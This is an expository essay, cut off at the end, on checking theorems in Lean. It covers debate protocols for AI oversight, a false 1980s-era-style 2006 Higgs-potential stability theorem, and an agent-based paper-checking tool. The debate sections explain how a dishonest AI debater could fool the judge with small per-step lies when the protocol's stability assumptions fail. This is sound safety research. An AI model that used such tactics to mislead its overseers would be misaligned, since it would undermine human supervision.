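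The failure depends on the cap being exact. If the deterministic latent may exceed the cap by any fixed amount, the constant latent meets the relaxed cap when λ is small enough, and its redundancy error is zero. The example also does not contradict Lorell's theorem. In this example, the stochastic latent's total error is a weighted average of I(X;Y) and h(q), the total errors of the constant latent and the copy of X, so at least one of those two has a total error no larger than the stochastic latent's.

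## The debate theorem for AI oversight, checked in Lean

Some of a theorem's assumptions are in its definitions, so a reader who checks only the list of hypotheses will miss them. An example comes from the theory of *debate*, a method Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 for supervising AI systems on tasks too large for a person to check. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a human judge chooses between them after looking at a small part of the argument.

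*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that drafts a long legal contract. Only human judgment can settle whether every passage is right, but reading the whole contract for each round of training would take too much human time. The paper models the full check as a computation of T steps that consults an *oracle*, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions and represents human judgment. Player A claims that the computation accepts, and player B disputes this. "Doubly efficient" means that an honest player does little more work than the computation itself takes, while the judge does far less. The dishonest player may have unlimited computing power.

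If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the protocol has A write out the whole computation, B point to one step, and the judge check that step with at most one question to the oracle. If A's result is wrong, some step is wrong, and B can find it by redoing the computation. The protocol works even if a single wrong answer would change the result.

### Debating about probabilities

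People disagree, though, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat a random oracle, which says yes to each question with some fixed probability. A single answer can then no longer show that a step is wrong. The players go through the computation one bit at a time:

1. A states a probability p̂ that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far.
2. A and B each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop the whole-number part. The next bit is 1 if the result is at most p̂.
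3. B may object, which ends the debate. The judge then puts this one question to the oracle r times. If the frequency of yes is within 1/(4d) of p̂, A wins, and otherwise B wins.
4. If B never objects, the last bit decides the debate.

The number d sets the precision. The sum in step 2 is uniformly random if at least one player chooses at random, so a dishonest player cannot bias the coin. In one of the paper's examples, A reviews studies on caffeine and learning and excludes one, stating that ¾ of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If B objects, human raters look at that study, and A wins if close to ¾ of them see the flaw.

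The judge cannot detect an error in p̂ much below 1/d, and A can tell a lie that small at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is *K-Lipschitz*, which means that if every oracle probability shifts by at most δ, the probability that the computation accepts shifts by at most Kδ. Every computation of T steps satisfies this for some K of order T. The number of questions the judge asks grows as K², so debate saves the judge work only if K is much smaller than √T.

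### The theorem in Lean

Geoffrey Irving announced the Lean version in Irving (2023), *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, and called it "a fairly simple theorem". In words, its hypotheses are:

- K is a positive number, and the computation is K-Lipschitz at the given oracle and input.
- The computation draws a fixed number of bits, and the last one is its answer.
- It gives the right answer with probability at least ⅔.
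- One player follows the prescribed strategy. The other may do anything.

The conclusion is that the judge sides with the honest player with probability at least ⅗. The paper states this as a *completeness* of ⅗, the chance that the judge accepts when A is honest and right, and a *soundness* of ⅖, the chance that the judge wrongly accepts when B is honest and right. Lean has ⅗ for both because it uses the honest player's chance of success in each case. Irving explained that the Lean figures only need to exceed ½. One can then repeat the debate and take the majority verdict.

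### Where the proof uses K

Both halves of the paper's proof replace the real oracle with an imaginary one that answers with the probabilities A has stated. Induction backwards from the last bit shows that the judge accepts about as often as the computation would with the imaginary oracle. An honest A gives estimates within 1/(8d) of the truth, and an honest B objects to any error of 3/(4d) or more. So whichever of them is honest, the imaginary oracle differs from the real one by less than 1/d at every question, except in rare cases that the proof counts separately.

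The proof uses the Lipschitz condition only in the last line of each half, not in the induction. There, the condition converts a difference of less than 1/d between the oracles into a difference of less than K/d between the acceptance probabilities. K/d is at most 1/150 because d is 150K rounded up.

| | A is honest and right | B is honest and right |
|---|---|---|
| Computation accepts with probability | at least ⅔ | at most ⅓ |
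| Lipschitz step | −1/150 | +1/150 |
| Sampling errors | × (49/50)² | + 1/25 + 1/50 |
| Judge accepts with probability | at least 0.63 | at most 0.40 |

The number 150 comes from the honest-B column. The other terms there add up to 59/150, and the target is ⅖, or 60/150, which leaves exactly 1/150 for the Lipschitz step. In the honest-A column, d = 24K would be enough.

The number of samples follows from d, because telling apart two probabilities that differ by 1/d takes on the order of d² samples. The paper has the judge take r = 192d² ln 100, or about 20 million times K². An honest player takes more, 192d² ln(100T) at every step, because it has to be right at all T steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not try to keep these numbers small, and Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound, would cut them to a sixth. The Lean version has different constants, and the paper advises readers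 to trust those over its own. Taken literally, though, the printed constants mean that even with K = 1 the judge saves no work until the computation has more than 20 million steps.

### A thousand calls that must all say yes

Suppose a computation accepts only if 1,000 oracle calls all return yes. If each call returns yes with probability 1, the computation always accepts. Lowering each probability to 0.999 lowers the probability of acceptance to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A shift of 0.001 changes the result by 0.63, so K is at least 630. For smaller shifts the ratio approaches 1,000, which is the exact value of K here.

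When the true probability is 0.998 at every call, the computation accepts with probability 0.135, so B is right. A claims a probability of 1 each time. If the players have wrongly assumed K = 1, then d = 150, and B objects only if B's estimate differs from A's claim by at least 1/(2d), or 0.0033. A's lie of 0.002 is too small to trigger an objection, so all 1,000 bits come out as yes and the judge accepts. With the correct K, B's tolerance is 0.0000033 and B objects at the first call, but the judge then needs 20 trillion samples to check a computation of only 1,000 calls.

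A majority vote is much less sensitive to changes in the probabilities. If the vote needs 500 yeses out of 1,000 and each true probability is 0.9, the result hardly changes until the probabilities have fallen by about 0.4, so K = 2.5 is enough. K therefore depends on how the computation combines the answers and on the true probabilities, not just on the number of calls.

### Without a bound on K

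If the players have no better bound on K, they can always set it to about T, and the theorem still holds. But the judge then asks on the order of T² questions, more than running the computation would take. If the players guess a smaller K, a dishonest A may win, as described above. The protocol does not test the guess, because the Lipschitz condition concerns what the computation would do with other oracles.

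No protocol can guarantee that a few questions to the oracle are enough without a bound on K. The following argument for this is not in the paper. Take a computation that accepts only if all N of its oracle calls return yes, and consider two oracles. The first returns yes with probability 1, so the computation always accepts. The second returns yes with probability 1 − 2/N, so the computation accepts only about 13.5% of the time. Whichever oracle is in use, let A argue as an honest player would with the first and B as an honest player would with the second. The judge then hears the same debate in both cases and can tell the oracles apart only if one of its own questions returns no. With q questions, the chance of that is at most 2q/N. But the judge has to accept with probability at least ⅗ in the first case and at most ⅖ in the second, so q must be at least N/10. For this computation K is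 of order N, so the number of questions must grow with K.

The growth as K² is also unavoidable in general. Suppose a computation takes the majority of a million calls, each of which returns yes with probability 0.5005 in one case and 0.4995 in the other. It accepts 84% of the time in the first case and 16% in the second, and K is about 800. By the same reasoning, the judge has to tell the two probabilities apart, which takes at least 40,000 questions.

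A related limit applies to protocols with only one AI player. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) drops the second player because debate assumes that the two are equally able and that one is truthful. The paper reports a result of Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that rules out such one-player protocols for computations in general. If the output depends on every oracle answer being right, the judge has to check every answer. This holds even for an oracle that isn't random, where two-player debate needs no stability condition. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the answers change, so about 1/ε spot checks are enough. The computation with 1,000 calls doesn't meet this condition for any ε of 1/1,000 or more, because changing a single answer can reverse its output.

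### What the definitions assume

The four hypotheses above are not all that the Lean theorem assumes. Its definitions contain further conditions:

| Definition | What it builds in |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Each answer is an independent random draw, and the players and the judge consult the same oracle |
| Computation (`Comp`) | A computation can question the oracle but cannot see how it works |
| Probability (`Prob`) | Every random choice has finitely many possible outcomes |
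| Protocol (`debate`) | The coin that decides each bit is fair |

The oracle's definition matters most for applying the theorem. The right answer is defined as the one the computation usually gives when it consults human judgment, so the theorem doesn't rule out systematic errors in that judgment. The players must also predict human judgment very accurately, since they sample from the same oracle as the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that this may overestimate what AI systems can do, and leave open whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough for the players.

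The condition on `Comp` makes it possible to count questions. Irving chose finite distributions because averages over them always exist, which removes many side conditions from the proofs. The restriction seems harmless here, because a player who chooses at random from infinitely many options is in effect mixing fixed strategies and cannot do better than the best of them.

The source of the fair coin differs from the paper, where the players produce it themselves in step 2. The paper proves that the coin is fair if either player is honest. In the Lean code, the randomness comes from outside the debate, so its fairness is an assumption of the model.

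The project's documentation, Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, notes further differences. The Lean proof counts only oracle queries as time and leaves out memory use. It also defines the Lipschitz condition for one input at a time, whereas the paper requires a single K for all inputs. This makes the formal theorem slightly stronger, because it still applies to the other inputs when a computation is fragile on a few.

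Another difference, which the formalizers do not list, concerns the imaginary oracle in the proof. At each step, the paper's induction changes the oracle's answer to one question to match A's claim. This is possible only if every step asks the oracle a question that no other step asks. But the paper's machines also take ordinary deterministic steps, and they may ask the same question many times. Two examples that are not in the paper show that each of these breaks the printed protocol.

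The first example is a machine that writes a 0, copies it 10,000 times and outputs the last copy. It never consults the oracle, so it is K-Lipschitz for K = 1, and d = 150. While the bit is 0, A claims at each copy that the next bit is 1 with probability 1/750. The judge tolerates errors up to 1/(4d), or 1/600, so B would lose by objecting. Each bit is drawn with the probability A claims, so over 10,000 steps the 0 almost certainly becomes a 1. A then has the 1 copied faithfully to the end and wins. This is easy to repair, because the judge can check deterministic steps exactly.

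Second, suppose a machine queries an oracle two million times with the same question, and the true probability of a yes is ½ each time. The machine accepts if the odd-numbered calls yield at least 354 more yeses than the even-numbered ones. This happens 31% of the time, so B is right. K = 1 is again enough, because changing the oracle affects odd and even calls alike. But A can claim a probability of 0.501 at odd calls and 0.499 at even ones. B tolerates errors of this size, and the machine then accepts about 99% of the time.

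The Lean model appears to rule out both examples. In the code Irving posted, every step draws a bit and gives the players the whole list of earlier bits. If that list is the question, no question occurs twice, and the Lipschitz condition covers a separate shift at every step. The second machine then has a K of about 1,100 instead of 1, and the judge needs far more than two million samples. The formal theorem therefore covers a narrower kind of machine than the paper's, because of how it defines a step.

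### Prover-estimator debate

In doubly-efficient debate, A has to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. Recursive debate avoids this by having A split a claim into subclaims and B pick one to dispute. A then splits that one further, and so on until they reach a claim the judge can check. But A may split a false claim so that neither player can tell which subclaim is false, which is called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose A claims that a product of two huge primes is itself prime. A divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Both players can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but B cannot tell which interval to dispute without factoring the number.

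In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), B only has to estimate the probability of each subclaim, instead of finding the flaw. A picks a subclaim and says whether B's estimate is too high or too low. In the next round, B estimates the probabilities of that subclaim's parts, and A scores points if these imply that B's earlier estimate was off in the direction A predicted. In the last round, human judgment replaces B's estimates.

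The new theorem replaces the Lipschitz condition with *(ε, ρ)-stability*, which requires that when each subclaim's probability of being true shifts by less than ε, the claim's probability shifts by less than ρε. The main theorem sets ρ = ½, so errors must shrink between the subclaims and the claim. For example, with ε = 0.1, if a claim requires two true subclaims to both hold, lowering each subclaim's probability from 1 to 0.9 lowers the claim's to 0.81, so an error of 0.1 grows to 0.19. If the claim instead depends on a majority vote of three true subclaims, its probability falls only to 0.972, and the error shrinks to 0.028. The most natural way to split a long argument, into two halves that must both be right, is therefore unstable.

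The proof uses stability only once, in the completeness half, where A is honest. A always picks the subclaim on which B's estimate is furthest from the truth. So in the last round where B's estimate for the disputed claim is off by more than ε, B's estimates for the claim's parts are all within ε of the truth. By stability, those estimates put the disputed claim within ρε of its true value, so they contradict B's earlier estimate for it by at least (1 − ρ)ε.

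With ε = 0.1 and ρ = ½, A gains at least 0.05 times that round's stake. The stakes grow by a factor of 80 each round, so A's earlier losses total at most 0.025 times that stake, and A has a net gain. If B's error lasts until the final round, human judgment exposes it, and the proof does not use stability in that case.

Without stability, B can badly misjudge a true claim and still give estimates that agree with each other, in which case A scores nothing in that round. For example, suppose the claim depends on ten true subclaims that must all hold. B can give the claim a probability of 0.35 and each subclaim 0.9, and these estimates agree because 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35.

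The soundness half, where A is dishonest, does not use stability. B needs only estimates that A cannot distinguish from the truth on average, and the proof shows that B can compute them with moderately more work than A does. An honest prover may therefore lose the debate if its argument is unstable, but instability doesn't help a dishonest prover. In the 2023 theorem, both halves use the Lipschitz condition, so a wrong K can lead the judge to accept a false answer. The new theorem also assumes, only for completeness, that some available prover can answer every subclaim correctly. Its guarantees hold on average over the inputs.

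While the 2025 paper was in preparation, Irving formalized in Lean an earlier theorem about indistinguishable estimates (Irving 2025, *Outcome indistinguishability*). He left out the part about how much data is needed, because the debate application needs only the existence of a small circuit. In their acknowledgments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues thank Lean for rejecting Irving's attempts at earlier proofs that he did not yet fully understand.

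Stability does become a safety matter if one has to create it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an argument can be made stable by replacing each human judgment with a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence. If the evidence is not independent, the new argument may reach a different conclusion from the old one, and querying the oracle cannot show whether the evidence is independent. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* gives a simple example in which all the pieces of evidence are wrong in the same cases. With eleven independent pieces that are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If all eleven are wrong in the same cases, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. Checking the pieces one by one does not reveal the problem, because each still has an error rate of 10%, and adding more evidence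 that is wrong in those same cases does not make the majority more accurate.

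## A stability theorem in particle physics that failed when formalized

Irving's debate theorem held in Lean with changed constants and a narrower definition of a step, but *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) reports that a widely cited theorem about Higgs fields, the main theorem of a 2006 paper, is false. Joseph Tooby-Smith, of the University of Bath, wanted to add some standard results to PhysLib, the largest physics library in Lean. He expected a "tick-box exercise" and picked a paper that looked easy to formalize and unlikely to contain a mistake.

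### Two Higgs fields and their energy

The Standard Model of particle physics has one Higgs field, which gives other elementary particles their mass. Its value at each point in space is a *doublet*, a pair of complex numbers. The two Higgs doublet model adds a second such field. T. D. Lee proposed the model in 1973 as an additional source of CP violation, a difference in how matter and antimatter behave. It remains one of the simplest and most popular extensions of the Standard Model.

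The *potential* V assigns an energy to each pair of values Φ₁ and Φ₂ that the fields can take at a point. It is *stable* if it is bounded from below, meaning that there is a number c such that V ≥ c for all Φ₁ and Φ₂. Otherwise, the fields could release energy forever by growing, and there would be no state of lowest energy. Kannike (2016) writes in *Vacuum Stability of a General Scalar Potential of a Few Fields* that a potential has to be bounded from below to be physical.

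Write a and b for the squared lengths of Φ₁ and Φ₂, and z for their complex inner product Φ₁†Φ₂. The general potential is V = V₂ + V₄, where

V₂ = m₁₁²a + m₂₂²b − 2 Re(m₁₂²z)

V₄ = ½λ₁a² + ½λ₂b² + λ₃ab + λ₄|z|² + Re(λ₅z²) + 2 Re((λ₆a + λ₇b)z).

The m's and λ's are the model's parameters, six real and four complex. Despite the squares in their notation, parameters such as m₁₁² can be negative, and m₁₂² can be complex. Doubling the fields multiplies V₂ by 4 and V₄ by 16, so physicists often test only the quartic part V₄, as Kannike does. This is safe if V₄ is positive for all nonzero fields. If V₄ is zero for some nonzero fields, the sign of V₂ also matters there.

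### The 2006 condition

Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues (2006), in *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model*, wanted to cover every case. They replaced the fields with four real numbers,

K₀ = a + b, K₁ = 2 Re z, K₂ = 2 Im z, K₃ = a − b,

which satisfy K₀ ≥ 0 and K₁² + K₂² + K₃² ≤ K₀². Any four numbers that satisfy these inequalities come from some pair of fields. K₀ measures the overall size of the fields, and the vector **k** = (K₁, K₂, K₃)/K₀, whose length is at most 1, gives what the paper calls a direction. For nonzero fields the potential becomes

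V = K₀J₂(**k**) + K₀²J₄(**k**),

where J₂ is a polynomial of degree at most one in **k** and J₄ one of degree at most two. Along a fixed direction, V is therefore just a quadratic function of the size K₀.

They then claimed that the potential is stable exactly when the following holds, which Tooby-Smith calls condition C:

For every **k** of length at most 1, either J₄(**k**) > 0, or J₄(**k**) = 0 and J₂(**k**) ≥ 0.

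They justified this condition by saying it is equivalent to V ≥ 0 for K₀ → ∞ "in all possible directions". Their Theorem 1 turns the condition into a test. One computes from the parameters at most ten numbers, the values of J₄ at its stationary points, and uses their signs to determine whether the potential is stable. If any value is zero, one also checks J₂. They described the theorem as a complete characterisation of stability.

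### The bound that depends on the direction

Tooby-Smith's formalization has 30 numbered pieces. Five are inputs that a reader has to check against the physics: the pair of doublets, the list of parameters, the formula for V, the definition of stability and the parameters of his counterexample. He derived the other 25 from these and wrote the code without extensive use of AI.

Lean verified most of the 2006 argument, including the inequalities for the K's, the fact that every allowed K comes from some pair of fields, the formula for V in terms of K, and the restatement of stability in terms of J₂ and J₄. It also verified that two pairs give the same K exactly when a symmetry of the Standard Model turns one pair into the other, so nothing physical is lost by working with K. Condition C is necessary for stability, because if J₄ is negative in some direction, or if J₄ is zero and J₂ is negative,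 V falls without limit as the fields grow in that direction.

The converse, from condition C to stability, is the inference that fails. Completing the square shows why. If J₄ > 0, then

K₀J₂ + K₀²J₄ = J₄(K₀ + J₂/(2J₄))² − J₂²/(4J₄).

If J₂ is negative, the lowest value of V in this direction is −J₂²/(4J₄), which V reaches at K₀ = −J₂/(2J₄). In every other case that condition C allows, V is never negative. So the condition gives the first of these statements, while stability is the second:

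- For every **k** there is a c such that, for every K₀ > 0, K₀J₂(**k**) + K₀²J₄(**k**) ≥ c.
- There is a c such that, for every **k** and every K₀ > 0, K₀J₂(**k**) + K₀²J₄(**k**) ≥ c.

The proof passes from a bound in each direction to one bound for all directions, much as Cauchy passed from pointwise to uniform convergence. This step assumes, without stating it, that J₂²/(4J₄) has a single upper bound over all directions with J₂ < 0. In Lean, a proof of stability has to supply c before **k** is given, so it can't use a c obtained by completing the square for one particular **k**.

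### A potential that falls without limit

To show that no other proof could succeed, Tooby-Smith gave a potential that meets condition C and is unstable. Its parameters are

m₁₁² = m₂₂² = 0, m₁₂² = i, λ₁ = λ₂ = λ₃ = λ₄ = λ₅ = 2, λ₆ = λ₇ = −2.

Substituting them into the formulas above gives V₂ = −2 Re(iz) = 2 Im z. In the quartic part, 2|z|² + 2 Re(z²) equals 4(Re z)², so

V₄ = (a + b)² − 4(a + b) Re z + 4(Re z)² = (a + b − 2 Re z)².

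The expression in the last bracket is the squared length of Φ₁ − Φ₂. The potential is therefore

V = 2 Im(Φ₁†Φ₂) + ‖Φ₁ − Φ₂‖⁴.

The potential looks stable. Its quartic part is never negative and is zero only when Φ₁ = Φ₂, where the quadratic part is also zero because Φ₁†Φ₁ is real.

Condition C holds. Dividing by the powers of K₀ gives J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². J₄ is never negative and is zero only if k₁ = 1. Since **k** has length at most 1, k₂ must then be 0, so J₂ = 0.

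For the instability, a simpler family of fields than the one in Tooby-Smith's paper is enough. Take a positive number r and let

Φ₁ = (r, 0) and Φ₂ = (r − i, 0).

The difference Φ₁ − Φ₂ is (i, 0), which has length 1 for every r, so V₄ = 1. The inner product is r(r − i) = r² − ir, so V₂ = −2r. Adding these gives V = 1 − 2r, which falls below any given number once r is large enough.

These fields do not stay in one direction. As r grows, **k** moves towards (1, 0, 0), the only point where J₄ is zero. If we instead fix the direction for some r and vary only the size of the fields, V has a lowest value:

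| r | J₂ | J₄ | Lowest V in this direction | V is positive once K₀ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.67 | 0.11 | −1 | 6 |
| 10 | −0.0995 | 0.0000248 | −100 | 4,020 |
| 100 | −0.0100 | 0.0000000025 | −10,000 | 4,000,200 |

J₂ and J₄ both approach zero, J₄ much faster, and J₂²/(4J₄) is exactly r². The 2006 claim about large K₀ is correct in each row, since V eventually becomes positive. The last column shows how large the field must be for that to happen, but there is no field size beyond which V is positive in every direction.

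Tooby-Smith refuted condition C in Lean but did not formalize Theorem 1, which reworks that condition. Applying the recipe to his potential by hand gives two stationary values of J₄ on the ball, 0 at (1, 0, 0) and 4 at (−1, 0, 0). Where J₄ is 0, J₂ is also 0, and Theorem 1 classifies such a potential as "marginally stable", so the theorem is false as stated.

### What is left of the theorem

Only that last verdict is wrong. The recipe distinguishes these cases:

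| J₄ at its stationary points | J₂ where J₄ = 0 | Verdict in 2006 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positive | – | Stable (strong sense) | Yes |
| At least one negative | – | Unstable | Yes |
| None negative, some zero | Always positive | Stable (weak sense) | Yes |
| None negative, some zero | Negative somewhere | Unstable | Yes |
| None negative, some zero | Never negative, but zero somewhere | Marginally stable | Not always |

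The first row is correct because a continuous function on a closed ball has a smallest value. If J₄ is positive everywhere, its smallest value m is positive. The absolute value of J₂ is at most some M, so V is never below −M²/(4m).

In the third row, J₂ is positive wherever J₄ is zero, so it is also positive at all points close enough to those zeros, and V cannot be negative there. On the rest of the ball, J₄ again has a positive smallest value, and the previous argument applies. This reasoning fails in the last row because J₂ can be negative arbitrarily close to a point where both functions are zero. Some potentials in that row are still stable. For example, deleting the quadratic term from the counterexample leaves ‖Φ₁ − Φ₂‖⁴, which is never negative.

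To cover all the rows at once, Tooby-Smith proved a corrected condition in Lean. The potential is stable if and only if there is a number c ≥ 0 such that, for every **k** of length at most 1,

J₄(**k**) ≥ 0, and if J₂(**k**) < 0 then J₂(**k**)² ≤ 4cJ₄(**k**).

This is the missing bound on J₂²/(4J₄), written so that it also makes sense where J₄ is zero. It removes K₀ from the problem, but one still has to find c. Condition C would have made that unnecessary. Tooby-Smith believes it is an open question whether a simpler condition exists. In principle one can eliminate c and **k**, because Alfred Tarski proved that any condition of this form is equivalent to some combination of polynomial equations and inequalities in the parameters. The general method for finding those equations and inequalities would probably be far too slow with this many parameters, so a practical condition is still missing.

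Tooby-Smith does not expect the error to affect later results much. Many authors test only the quartic part, and the error doesn't invalidate conclusions about that part. The two applications in the 2006 paper also seem safe. One uses the strong condition. In the other, the minimal supersymmetric extension of the Standard Model, V₄ vanishes in some directions, but the paper uses the weak condition there, with its strict inequality J₂ > 0.

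The counterexample lies on the border between stable and unstable potentials. Adding δK₀² to it changes J₄ to (1 − k₁)² + δ. The potential is then stable in the strong sense if δ is positive and unstable if δ is negative. Condition C is correct for every δ except 0. Even when the potential is stable, its lowest value is about −1/(4√δ), which falls without limit as δ shrinks towards 0. It is about −25 for δ = 0.0001 and −2,500 for δ = 0.00000001.

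The original authors responded with a formal *Correction* (2026) in the *European Physical Journal C*, where the paper had appeared. The journal received it on 16 April, five weeks after the date on Tooby-Smith's paper, and published it online on 6 July, almost twenty years after the original. A revised text of *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model* limits its search for minima to potentials that are stable in the strong or the weak sense, which excludes the marginal case.

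### One error among the first papers tried

Tooby-Smith believes this is the first non-trivial error that formalization has revealed in a research-level physics paper. Earlier formalizations, including one of a theorem in quantum information, had revealed minor imprecisions. The paper was also one of the first research papers in physics that anyone tried to formalize, so he makes what he calls a "worrying extrapolation" that the literature contains many such errors.

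He may be right, but we can hardly tell from one case how many papers are faulty. Suppose people had tried to formalize five papers and one had failed. If the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of faulty papers would run from 0.5% to 72%. With one failure in ten, it would run from 0.3% to 45%. Either result would rule out a rate of practically zero, but little else.

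The sample was also not random. Tooby-Smith chose a mathematical paper that many others use as a standard reference, and he expected it to be correct. If such papers are more reliable than average, the error rate elsewhere is higher. But the 2006 paper also contained an exact "if and only if" claim about a family of potentials with fourteen real parameters, which a single exceptional potential is enough to refute. Many physics papers contain no claim of this kind. Their weak points are more likely to be approximations, data or the choice of model, which a proof assistant takes as inputs. Reporting may also skew the sample, because a researcher who finds a false theorem through formalization can publish that result on its own, while a formalization that turns up no error may only be added to a library.

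Formalization has a longer record in mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists formalized theorems, including the four-colour theorem, the odd-order theorem, the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem. This list cannot be used to estimate an error rate either, because a false theorem could never be on it, and people who formalize a true theorem can repair gaps in its proof as they go.

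Kevin Buzzard and colleagues had started to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem when an error came to light in an old proof underlying a widely used branch of mathematics, according to a summary of a *New Scientist* report that Wheeler (2024) passed on in *Article "Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof"*. *Scientific American* reports that Math, Inc.'s AI systems, which turned the proof of the best sphere packing in 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines of Lean, can detect and correct minor errors in papers. But when Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared parts of Anthropic's AI-generated proof with the papers behind it, none of the differences he investigated established an error in the literature. This is weaker evidence for the papers than it sounds, because some of the Lean results cover only the special curves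 that the proof needs, so Lean never checked the papers' more general statements.

Any estimate also depends on what one counts. Boas's "half the time" referred to wrong proofs, whether or not their conclusions were true. The 2006 theorem's conclusion is also false, which is presumably less common, and as far as Tooby-Smith could tell, nobody had publicly objected to it for two decades, which is rarer still. A false theorem can probably last that long in a well-read paper because its readers use the parts that are true. Physicists who tested only the quartic part, or who required J₂ to be strictly positive, got correct answers and had no reason to look at the case where both functions vanish.

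Ordinary checking finds errors in this area too. In 2018 an erratum in the same journal added a missing condition to another set of stability criteria for the two Higgs doublet model, which covered the quartic part with real couplings. In one case, the derivation had assumed that checking the two extreme values of the cosine of an angle was enough, but the minimum could lie between them.

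## An AI review of a causal inference paper

Tooby-Smith tested another group's theorem and wrote the Lean code largely without AI. In *PaperFormalizer*, Tan, Syrgkanis and Blanchet (2026) describe a tool that has AI agents do most of this work and is intended for authors who want to check their own papers. They tried it on three of their own. In one, about the effects of policies in extreme events, five of the seven results did not hold as printed.

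### From the paper to Lean

An agent first turns the paper's LaTeX source into a graph. Each definition, assumption, lemma, theorem or cited result becomes a node, and an arrow runs from it to every statement that uses it. This is proof tracing between whole statements, not yet between the steps of a proof.

A second agent, the reviewer, goes through the graph in dependency order. It checks whether each node matches the paper, whether it has exactly one sensible reading, and whether the statement is true and its proof establishes it. To call a result false, the reviewer has to produce a counterexample that fits the setting of the paper. When a result fails only in degenerate cases that any reader would exclude, such as a variance of zero, the reviewer adds a side condition instead. It also checks that the source of each cited result proves what the paper uses it for.

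For each error, another agent proposes a small repair and a separate reviewer checks it. If the repair would substantively change a main result, the run pauses for the author to decide. The author can accept the repair, decline it, ask for a different one or withdraw the finding as a misreading. The agents apply the other repairs and mark them in the paper, with the original text in red and the new text in blue.

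The agents write Lean only after this. They draft each statement with its proof left open, compare it with the paper, and then fill in the proof without using `sorry` or any axioms beyond Lean's standard ones. An OpenAI model does most of the work, and a Claude model acts as a second reviewer of the finished proofs. If a statement turns out to be false at this stage, the agents ask the author's permission to go back and repair it. Finally, they link each hypothesis of each Lean theorem to the assumption it formalizes in the paper, and flag hypotheses with no counterpart in the text. Authors can therefore look for hidden assumptions even if they can't read a Lean proof.

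### Measuring an effect in the worst storms

*Estimation of Treatment Effects in Extreme and Unobserved Data* (Tan, Blanchet and Syrgkanis, 2025) is about estimating a policy's effect in events so rare that the data contain few of them. One of the examples in their presentation at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, was Hurricane Harvey, which caused inland flood losses that Texas can expect once in 250 to 350 years.

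Suppose the policy is building flood walls. For each place, X describes known features such as its location, and D is 1 if it has a wall and 0 if not. Y is the outcome. U is a list of non-negative numbers that measure the storm's severity, such as wind speed and rainfall, and ‖U‖ is their sum. Each place has two *potential outcomes*, Y(1) with a wall and Y(0) without one. We observe only the one that matches D.

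Outcomes can grow without limit as storms get worse, so Tan and colleagues divide by a power of the severity. Writing E for an average, they define the effect as

θ = lim E[(Y(1) − Y(0))/t^α | ‖U‖ > t] as t → ∞,

where the condition after the bar restricts the average to storms more severe than t. They make three assumptions:

- *Exogeneity*: among places with the same X, D is independent of the pair Y(1), Y(0).
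- U is independent of X and D, and has a heavy tail with index β. Doubling a large t divides the chance of exceeding it by about 2^β, and the direction U/‖U‖ becomes independent of the size ‖U‖ in the tail.
- The observed average outcome f(X, d, U), taken over places with the same X and U and with D = d, is close to ‖U‖^α · g(X, d, U/‖U‖) in severe storms.

Proposition 3.3 then splits the effect into a factor for direction and a factor for size:

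θ = lim E[g(X, 1, U/‖U‖) − g(X, 0, U/‖U‖) | ‖U‖ > t] × lim E[(‖U‖/t)^α | ‖U‖ > t].

The second factor equals β/(β − α), so it can be computed from an estimate of β. The proof has four steps:

1. Replace Y(1) − Y(0) by f(X, 1, U) − f(X, 0, U).
2. Divide this difference by ‖U‖^α and multiply it by ‖U‖^α again.
3. Replace f/‖U‖^α by g, with an error that vanishes as t grows.
4. Replace the average of the product by the product of the averages, because size and direction are independent in the limit.

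Step 1 fails. Exogeneity makes places with and without walls comparable when we average over all storms, but f compares places hit by equally severe storms, where the two groups may differ. Ruling this out requires D to be independent of the potential outcomes given both X and U, and the paper assumes independence given only X.

U being independent of D doesn't help either. When two fair coins are tossed, the first result, the second result and whether they match are three facts. Any two of them are independent, but together they determine the third.

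### Why the formula gives 3/2 and the effect is 3/4

The reviewer's counterexample works the same way as the coins. Let Y be the damage that a wall prevents, so Y(0) = 0. A fair coin flip determines whether each place has a wall. The severity ‖U‖ is a number W of at least 1 that exceeds w with probability w⁻³, so β = 3. The example doesn't use X or the direction of U.

Where there is a wall, it prevents damage W. Where there is none, a wall would prevent

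T(W) = (1 − W⁻³)^(−1/3),

which is large in mild storms and close to 1 in severe ones:

| Share of storms at least this severe | W | T(W) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.04 | 2.15 |
| 50% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 10% | 2.15 | 1.04 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.0003 |

T assigns the same amounts to storms in the opposite order. W⁻³ and 1 − W⁻³ are both uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so Y(1) has the same distribution in places with and without walls. Exogeneity therefore holds, as do the other assumptions. The observed average is exactly ‖U‖ with a wall and 0 without, so α = 1 and g is 1 or 0.

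So the first factor in the formula is 1 − 0 = 1, the second is 3/(3 − 1) = 3/2, and their product is 3/2.

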